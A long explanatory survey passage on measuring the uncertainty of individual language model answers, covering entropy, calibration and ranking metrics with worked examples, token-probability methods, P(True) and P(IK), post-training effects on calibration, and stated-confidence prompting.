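# Measuring the uncertainty of individual language model answers: methods, surveys and the link to overall reliability

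## What it means to put an uncertainty on a single answer

Response-level uncertainty quantification gives each answer from a large language model a score for how likely that answer is to be wrong. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so readers can't easily tell from the wording alone which answers to check.

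Most published test results are averages. An accuracy of 90% on a medical exam means that one answer in ten was wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the problem with a patient who cares more about how reliable a test result is in her own case than about how reliable it is on average.

*Confidence* is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that a single answer is correct. *Response-level uncertainty* is one minus confidence, so an answer with confidence 0.8 has uncertainty 0.2. Many methods produce scores on some other scale, often with no upper limit, and these scores only rank answers from less to more doubtful.

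### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token on the list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A program called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

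*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes a toy customer-service assistant whose next token can be to look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. A function called softmax converts their raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so it looks up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it takes one of the other three about 36 times in 100. Dividing the raw scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax changes how evenly the probability is spread. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the look-up to 0.869, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453.

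An early draw affects everything after it, because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. The possibilities multiply fast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of twenty tokens, so nobody can list all the answers a model might give along with their probabilities. The probability of one particular answer is easy to get, though. It is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

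$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *s* the answer, *sᵢ* its *i*-th token and *s*₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it. Computing the product requires the token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Researchers call a method white-box if it needs token probabilities or the model's internal states, and black-box if it needs only the text of answers.

Repeated answers often differ even at a temperature of zero, which most software treats as greedy decoding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the problem to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and on fast servers the order depends partly on which requests are processed together. When the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen,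 and the answers diverge from there. Hydari and Iqbal add causes outside the model, such as a changed database entry, a newly retrieved document or an updated model version. Repeated answers can therefore disagree for reasons other than gaps in the model's knowledge.

### A score for the question and a score for the answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, drew a distinction that later surveys took over. They write *U(x)* for a quantity that depends only on the question: how widely the model's possible answers spread. They write *C(x, s)* for a quantity that depends on the question and on one particular answer. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

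$$U(x) = -\sum_s p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x)$$

which is zero when a single answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. The simplest choice for *C(x, s)* is the answer's own probability, *p(s | x)*. *Question-level uncertainty* is a convenient name for *U(x)*, since plenty of authors use "uncertainty" and "confidence" as plain antonyms and leave the reader to work out which of the two quantities they have computed.

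*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the question "What is the capital of France" to distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in an answer. Question-level uncertainty covers all plausible answers, such as Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, whereas confidence concerns Paris alone. In an invented example, a model gives Paris a probability of 0.94, Lyon 0.04 and Toulouse 0.02. The entropy is 0.38 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three answers, so the question looks easy. A sampling decoder will still produce "Lyon" four times in a hundred. The question-level score is the same whether the model answers "Paris" or "Lyon", so only a score tied to the answer can flag the mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, observe that low uncertainty about the question combined with low confidence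 in the answer seldom matters in classification, where a system normally outputs its top choice. This combination comes up much more with language models, because they sample their answers.

Conversely, high confidence in one answer does not guarantee low uncertainty, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, because uncertainty also depends on the probabilities of all the other answers. For example, if the top answer has probability 0.7 and a single other answer has the remaining 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If thirty other answers have probability 0.01 each instead, the entropy is 2.35 bits, although confidence in the top answer is still 0.7.

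Neither quantity is by itself the probability that the answer is right. A model that learned a false claim in training can assign it a probability of 0.94 and repeat it every time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss such confident errors.

### Chance and ignorance

There are two different reasons to be unsure, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with two examples. Before a coin toss, even the best possible model can offer only probabilities for heads and tails. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the question itself and which no further information removes. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary settles the matter (it means "head"). This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

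Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be present at once. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that someone has just handed you. You don't know whether it is fair. A thousand practice flips would tell you, but the next flip would be as random as before. For language models, the typical aleatoric case is a question with several valid answers. Lin and colleagues (2023) use the question "When did the Philadelphia Eagles win their latest Super Bowl?" At the time, their latest win was the February 2018 game, which belonged to the 2017 season, so either year was defensible.

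Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, show how to compute the split for models that generate text one token at a time. They train several versions of a model from different random starting points and treat them as samples of the parameter settings *θ* that the training data *D* would support. The total then divides as follows:

$$\underbrace{H[P(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[P(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{expected conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{I[y, \theta \mid x, D]}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

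Total entropy is the entropy of the versions' average prediction. Expected conditional entropy is the average of the versions' entropies and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much the versions' predictions differ and represents epistemic uncertainty.

An example with two versions shows how the split works. For the coin, both versions give heads a probability of 0.5. Their average is also 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each version's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. For *kichwa*, suppose one version gives "head" a probability of 1 and the other gives "tail" a probability of 1. The average is again 0.5 and the total 1 bit, but each version's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two versions instead give "head" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is still 1 bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53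 epistemic.

Malinin and Gales could do this because their systems were small by present standards; they trained ten translation models per language pair and six speech recognisers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that large language models have too many parameters for this, and that the parameters are often inaccessible. Most scores for language models therefore measure only total uncertainty, and some researchers dispute that the classical split suits these models at all.

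### The right-or-wrong mark

Researchers cannot look up the true uncertainty of an answer, so they judge an uncertainty score by how well it predicts whether the answer is correct, which they can check when they have a reference answer. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested uncertainty scores against correctness.

The mark is called the *correctness label*, and there are several ways to set it. Exact string matching is simple, but it counts "$0.10" as wrong when the reference says "10 cents". Measures of word overlap, such as ROUGE, allow more variation but still compare only the wording. Human graders understand meaning but are expensive. Many studies now use another language model as the judge. Lin and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the question, the reference answer and the response, asked for a score between 0 and 1, and counted anything above 0.7 as correct.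 When people checked a sample, the judge's accuracy was about 95%. Errors in the labels affect every figure below. Some tasks, such as summarising a document, have no single correct output, which is one reason most experiments use short factual questions.

### Four answers, worked through

Take four answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and suppose that the labels come out right, wrong, right, wrong.

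*Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The example has two correct answers, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.3, which makes four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Halving every confidence would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

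*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the observed share of correct answers: of all the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Liu and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s \mid x) \mid C(x,s) = c] = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

where *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Test sets rarely hold many answers with exactly the same confidence, so expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

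$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

This example uses two bins of equal width, split at 0.5. The lower bin holds one answer, with confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0, for a gap of 0.3. The upper bin holds three answers, with average confidence 0.767 and accuracy 0.667, for a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers, one quarter and three quarters, gives an ECE of 0.15.

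That figure depends heavily on the bins. Two bins with two answers each give 0.20. With ten equal-width bins every answer sits alone and the ECE rises to 0.40. Four answers exaggerate the problem, but ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, who use ten equal-width bins for their own ECE, warn that results are sensitive to the choice. They rely mainly on the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

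$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

and lower is better. The example gives (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.225, and most of that comes from the wrong answer at 0.8. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its true belief. As for scale, guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% earns 0.1875 in expectation. On the 200 multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Bench*, the best of fifteen models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, and five did worse than the random guesser.

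A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among the answers a user keeps against the share kept, as the user discards the most uncertain answers first. With all four answers, the error rate is 50%. Dropping the answer at 0.3 lowers it to 33%. Then also dropping the one at 0.6 raises it back to 50%, because that answer was right and the wrong answer at 0.8 remains. With only the top answer left, the error rate is zero. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses the equivalent accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy among the kept answers against the share rejected.

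Lin and colleagues used the same curve on real data. When they kept only the half of the TriviaQA quiz questions on which Meta's LLaMA model had the least question-level uncertainty, accuracy rose from 62% to around 90%. They also used the area under the curve to check whether scoring answers individually works better. One score they tested comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. On the LLaMA quiz answers, the area was 65.0 (out of 100) when they averaged this score over all the answers to a question, and 67.3 when they applied it to each answer separately. With the newer LLaMA 2, scoring answers separately lowered the area slightly, from 82.5 to 82.2. Answer-specific scores did better in most of their comparisons, though often by small margins.

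The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) condenses a rejection curve into one number. In Malinin and Gales's version, a human expert corrects every rejected answer, and the curve tracks the error rate over the whole set. In the example, the user rejects the answers in the order 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, and the error rate falls from 50% to 25%, stays there, then drops to zero. Rejecting at random would, on average, give a straight line from 50% to zero. A perfect score would put both wrong answers first, so the error rate would reach zero after two rejections. PRR is the area between the actual curve and the random line, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random line, which here is 0.0625 / 0.125 = 0.5. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random.

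*ReDAct* (2026) instead computes the ratio from the average quality of the answers kept, and stops after rejecting half the answers so that extreme rejection cannot inflate the result. Under this version, the same four answers score 0.4. PRRs from different papers can be compared only after checking which version each paper used.

### A perfectly calibrated score that is no use

Two of the four answers are right. Suppose a method gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 to match this overall accuracy. The table compares it with the original scores and with a method that ranks both right answers above both wrong ones but gives all four a confidence above 0.95.

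| Confidences (answers: right, wrong, right, wrong) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE, two equal-width bins | PRR, expert-correction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 | 1 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 1 |

The constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because exactly half of the answers are correct. But a user can't tell from it which answers to doubt. Any system whose average accuracy is known can be calibrated in the same way, by assigning that average to every answer, and Liang and colleagues mention this as a reason to keep ranking and calibration apart. The bottom row ranks the answers perfectly, but anyone who took "96%" at face value would be badly misled.

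The original set has the best Brier score of the three, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and how well correct answers are separated from incorrect ones. A bad Brier score alone therefore doesn't show which of the two is at fault. Reporting AUROC and a calibration measure together would show this, but 81 of the 146 papers that test against correctness report only ranking metrics.

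### What the scores are for

Whether an uncertainty score needs to rank answers well or be calibrated depends on how it will be used. If a clinic has the staff to review a tenth of a model's answers, it only needs a score that ranks answers well enough to find the tenth most likely to be wrong. A rule such as "reply only when the chance of being right is at least 95%" needs calibrated scores, meaning that answers scored at 95% are right about 95% of the time. The simplest uses are abstaining from an answer and sending it for human review, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues add routing a hard question to a stronger model or spending more computation on it.

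Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is to ask the user what they meant, so the reason for the doubt matters as well as its size. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that a system forced to answer may not need to distinguish chance from ignorance, but the distinction is useful to a system that can wait, refuse or look for more information. If a user asks who won the Super Bowl in a given year, the model can resolve the ambiguity by asking whether they mean the season or the calendar year. A model that doesn't know a Swahili word should instead consult a dictionary or decline to answer.

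## 2021 to 2022: token probabilities and models that grade their own answers

The cheapest way to score an answer is to use the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. Researchers usually add up their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities themselves:

$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so a long answer usually ends up with a low probability even when it is right. Dividing the sum by *L* gives the length-normalised log-probability, and perplexity restates that average on another scale:

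$$\bar{\ell}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\log p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{perplexity}(s) = e^{-\bar{\ell}(s)}$$

Perplexity is 1 when every token has a probability of 1. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a geometric average token probability of 1/4, so higher values mean more uncertainty.

### A short wrong answer and a long right one

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. In this invented example, every word is one token. The model's first word is "Sydney" with probability 0.3 and "The" with probability 0.5. After "The", the words "capital of Australia is" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The last word is then "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with 0.35 or "Melbourne" with 0.05.

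| Answer | Label | Sequence probability | Average token probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | right | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | wrong | 0.14 | 0.72 | 1.40 |

Sequence probability ranks the one-word wrong answer above the correct sentence. Length normalisation puts the correct sentence first, but it gives the same false claim a score of 0.30 as a single word and 0.72 as a sentence. The scores of the correct and false sentences also differ by only 0.06, although the model gave "Canberra" nearly twice the probability of "Sydney". Five of the six tokens mostly restate the question, and including them reduces the effect of the one token that determines whether the answer is right.

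Mean token entropy uses the model's whole distribution at each position instead of the probability of the chosen token alone:

$$\bar{H}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid s_{<i}, x)\,\log p(v \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. The two sentences in the example get exactly the same mean token entropy. They share their first five tokens, and the entropy at the last position is 1.19 bits whichever city the decoder draws. Malinin and Gales measured how much this matters when the aim is to find bad outputs. On English-to-German translation, the probabilities of the chosen tokens gave a prediction rejection ratio of 0.46, against 0.28 for token entropies. The gap was smaller for clean recorded speech, at 0.66 against 0.61. Their explanation is that a sentence has many acceptable translations, so the probabilities of words the system didn't choose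 add a lot of irrelevant information.

To estimate the entropy over whole answers, called *predictive entropy*, Malinin and Gales sample *S* answers and divide each log-probability by the length of its answer:

$$\hat{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L_j}\log p(s^{(j)} \mid x)$$

This is a question-level score, and it rises whenever a question has many good answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 200 answers per question and used a version of the estimate without the division by length. On programming tasks, its AUROC fell as the models got larger, because larger models wrote a wider variety of correct programs.

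### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities. Each letter stands for an entire answer, so the model doesn't have to divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

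*P(True)* turns any open question into a multiple-choice one. The model first writes an answer, then gets a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and two options for judging that answer, (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option (A). It scores one particular answer, and the answer's length and phrasing no longer enter the calculation directly.

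Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration considerably but improved the ranking of right and wrong answers less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. For a question about the third president of the United States, for instance, the prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, then asked whether Monroe was correct. These samples helped most with short answers, and less with computer programs and worked mathematical solutions. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones, so a model's own best answers are fairly hard for it to grade.

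*P(IK)*, short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely an answer is to be right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them right or wrong. They then added a small output layer, called a head, and trained it together with the rest of the model to make this estimate. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model, with AUROC first and the Brier score second. For these figures, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

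| Test questions | Head trained on trivia only | Head trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic questions well but was nearly useless on missing words, where it gave every question a low probability. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always predicting 0.5. Neither version of the head was trained on the school mathematics problems. Their Brier scores on those problems look better than they should because the model failed most of them, so low predictions were nearly always accurate.

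P(IK) did change with information in the prompt. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

It is less clear that P(IK) measures what a particular model knows, since the head could simply learn which questions are hard. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only model B answered correctly. B's averages showed a similar gap in the other direction. A perfect predictor would have given values near 1 and 0, so the model-specific part of the signal was real but small.

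P(IK) is also a question-level score, so it cannot identify a wrong sampled answer to a question the model usually gets right. A high value also does not always imply knowledge. In the paper's example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked integers at random.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

Most of these results come from *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Companies then use post-training to make a model follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards answers that score well on a reward based on human ratings. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of test questions.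 With two options, this temperature turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.76. They warned that heavier training might damage calibration in ways that no temperature setting could fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement. On a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. The two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI tried. The comparison between the versions is sound, but the 0.007 is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI counted the probabilities of all four options. Kadavath and colleagues note that the usual convention of counting only the top option gives a larger error.

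Token probabilities were much better calibrated in some models than in others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, as it did in Anthropic's multiple-choice tests.

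Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation based on the training objective instead of size. Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer 70% on some group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. With two possible answers, the average penalty is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Pre-training should already have found any such improvement that is easy to learn, which leaves the model calibrated. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. The claim that pre-training finds them is partly conjecture, and it requires that the model can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer.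 RLHF and similar methods optimise something else, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them.

Their experiments, more than 650 in all, mostly agree with this. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. In a comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports the worst calibration for DPO, and proposes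 further fine-tuning to correct it.

Written reasoning also worsened calibration, as expected from the theory, because a model that works through a problem can't predict its final answer in advance. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so a single temperature setting is unlikely to correct both.

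If base models stay calibrated, they can serve as a reference for post-trained ones. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) aligns a post-trained model's confidence with that of a pre-trained model, without correctness labels. The method cut the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0% with Google's small Gemma-3-12B as the reference. On medical multiple-choice questions, it cut the error of a Llama model trained with DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%.

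### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Even perfectly calibrated token probabilities would only measure how likely the next word is, which may have little to do with whether the answer is true. In a mathematics solution examined in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252. The main alternatives were "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173). All three are ordinary ways to start a sentence, so the low probability mainly reflects a choice of wording.

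A common response is to replace the equal weights in the length-normalised score with weights *wᵢ* that reflect each token's relevance and add up to 1:

$$\bar{\ell}_w(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

In the Australian example, giving the city's name a weight of 0.5 and each of the other five tokens 0.1 lowers the average token probability from 0.78 to 0.70 for the right sentence and from 0.72 to 0.54 for the wrong one. This widens the gap between them from 0.06 to 0.16.

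Choosing the weights is the difficult part. *MARS* (2024), short for meaning-aware response scoring, bases them on how much each token contributes to the meaning of the answer. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes two other approaches. Focus uses a second model to emphasise keywords and certain types of names. CCP compares the meanings of the candidate tokens at each step to separate doubt about facts from doubt about phrasing. For computer code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and measures how much each token receives from later tokens. An improbable token then counts for more when much of the later code depends on it.

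Long reasoning makes the dilution worse. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the opening of an answer and a few high-uncertainty tokens are enough for a useful score. Another method, UQAC, traces attention backwards from the final answer to select the tokens that led to it, then multiplies their probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this product depends on the number of tokens selected as well as their probabilities. If every selected token has a probability of 0.95, ten tokens give 0.60 and forty give 0.13. This is the same length problem as before, so a good result for the method doesn't show that the probabilities were responsible.

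### Semantic Energy

Reweighting cannot help when the model gives a false answer a high probability at every token that matters. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of uncertainty in the *logits*, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. The idea is that the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, is higher in situations that training covered well.

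The method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as in *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. The uncertainty of a group *C* is then

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{L_s}\sum_{i=1}^{L_s} z_i$$

where *n* is the total number of samples and *zᵢ* is the logit of the chosen token. High logits make the uncertainty low. When logits are positive, so does a large group.

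Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on one English and one Chinese set of factual questions. Semantic Energy had an AUROC between 0.748 and 0.810, which was 0.028 to 0.059 higher than semantic entropy in each case. The comparison is more informative for questions on which all the sampled answers agreed. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Semantic Energy reached 0.589 to 0.667, which is better than chance but still a weak signal.

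The method's theoretical basis is also shaky. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the pre-training penalty, so the penalty does not determine the logits' overall level. The derivation assumes for simplicity that a normalising sum stays constant from token to token. Access to logits is another obstacle. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek provided log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Users cannot recover the original logits from these, because normalising removes their overall level.

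### Bayesian and ensemble methods

Ensembles, and Bayesian methods that estimate a probability distribution over a model's parameters, both target epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales found this useful for detecting text in the wrong language. Given French text, their English-to-German translation ensemble often copied it to the output with high confidence. Total entropy therefore ranked French as less uncertain than English, with an AUROC of 0.22 to 0.27 for detecting the French text, while a measure of disagreement between the ensemble's models reached 0.80. Total uncertainty worked better for finding bad translations of ordinary English. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, call the amount of computation that full Bayesian networks need prohibitive. Two less demanding methods build on LoRA, which freezes the original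 model and trains only a small set of added weights. Laplace-LoRA fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values of those weights, and LoRA ensembles train several sets of them. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, still rate both as computationally demanding because they require fine-tuning and full access to the model. Users also have to run several versions of the weights for every question.

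## From 2022: asking the model to state its confidence

Nearly every method in the previous section needs token probabilities or other data from inside the model, but companies that sell access to a model often return only its text. *Stated confidence* needs only text, because the model is asked to write down how sure it is. It works with any chatbot and uses a few extra tokens. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that a stated confidence also has the advantage of referring to the claim as a whole, however the model words it.

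The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a percentage together. Other prompts ask for the confidence in a second message, or offer a fixed list of phrases. The list in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The model has to pick one without explaining its choice.

### Training GPT-3 to doubt its arithmetic

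In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show that a model could learn to state its confidence with reasonable calibration. They chose arithmetic because the problems that were hard for OpenAI's GPT-3 differed from those that are hard for people, so it couldn't succeed by copying human expressions of doubt. They wrote 21 kinds of task and divided them into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. For each sub-task used in training, they collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and calculated the share that were right. They then trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of these answers, each labelled with the accuracy for its sub-task. If GPT-3 got 30% of a subtraction sub-task right, every answer in that sub-task was labelled 30%, including the correct ones.

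The training questions covered only addition and subtraction. One test set covered multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores.

| Source of the confidence | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
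| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on the first test set. On the second, it did worse than both kinds of token probability and no better than always giving the same number. Even its score of 0.220 on the first set is modest, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. GPT-3 was also underconfident on the first set, where its median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% on the training tasks.

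The labels are a further limitation, because every answer in a sub-task had the same one. Training therefore rewarded GPT-3 for recognising hard types of question, but not for distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one of the same type. As a result, it learned something closer to a question-level score.

### Comparing prompts

By 2023, chat models could state their confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared ways of asking five of these models for their confidence, using trivia questions, school science questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Because most of the models did not provide token probabilities, the researchers instead sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common one. The table shows the expected calibration error for GPT-4.

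| Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| A phrase, converted using a survey of people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| A phrase, converted using its measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

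Asking for four guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets, perhaps because the model had to divide its confidence among alternatives. Psychologists have found that considering alternatives also makes people less overconfident. The last two rows use the same phrases from the model but convert them to numbers differently. The first uses the numbers that 123 survey respondents gave to phrases such as "likely". The second uses how often GPT-4 was right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. Switching to the second method cut the error on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.082, so much of the miscalibration came from the numbers attached to the phrases and was easy to correct.

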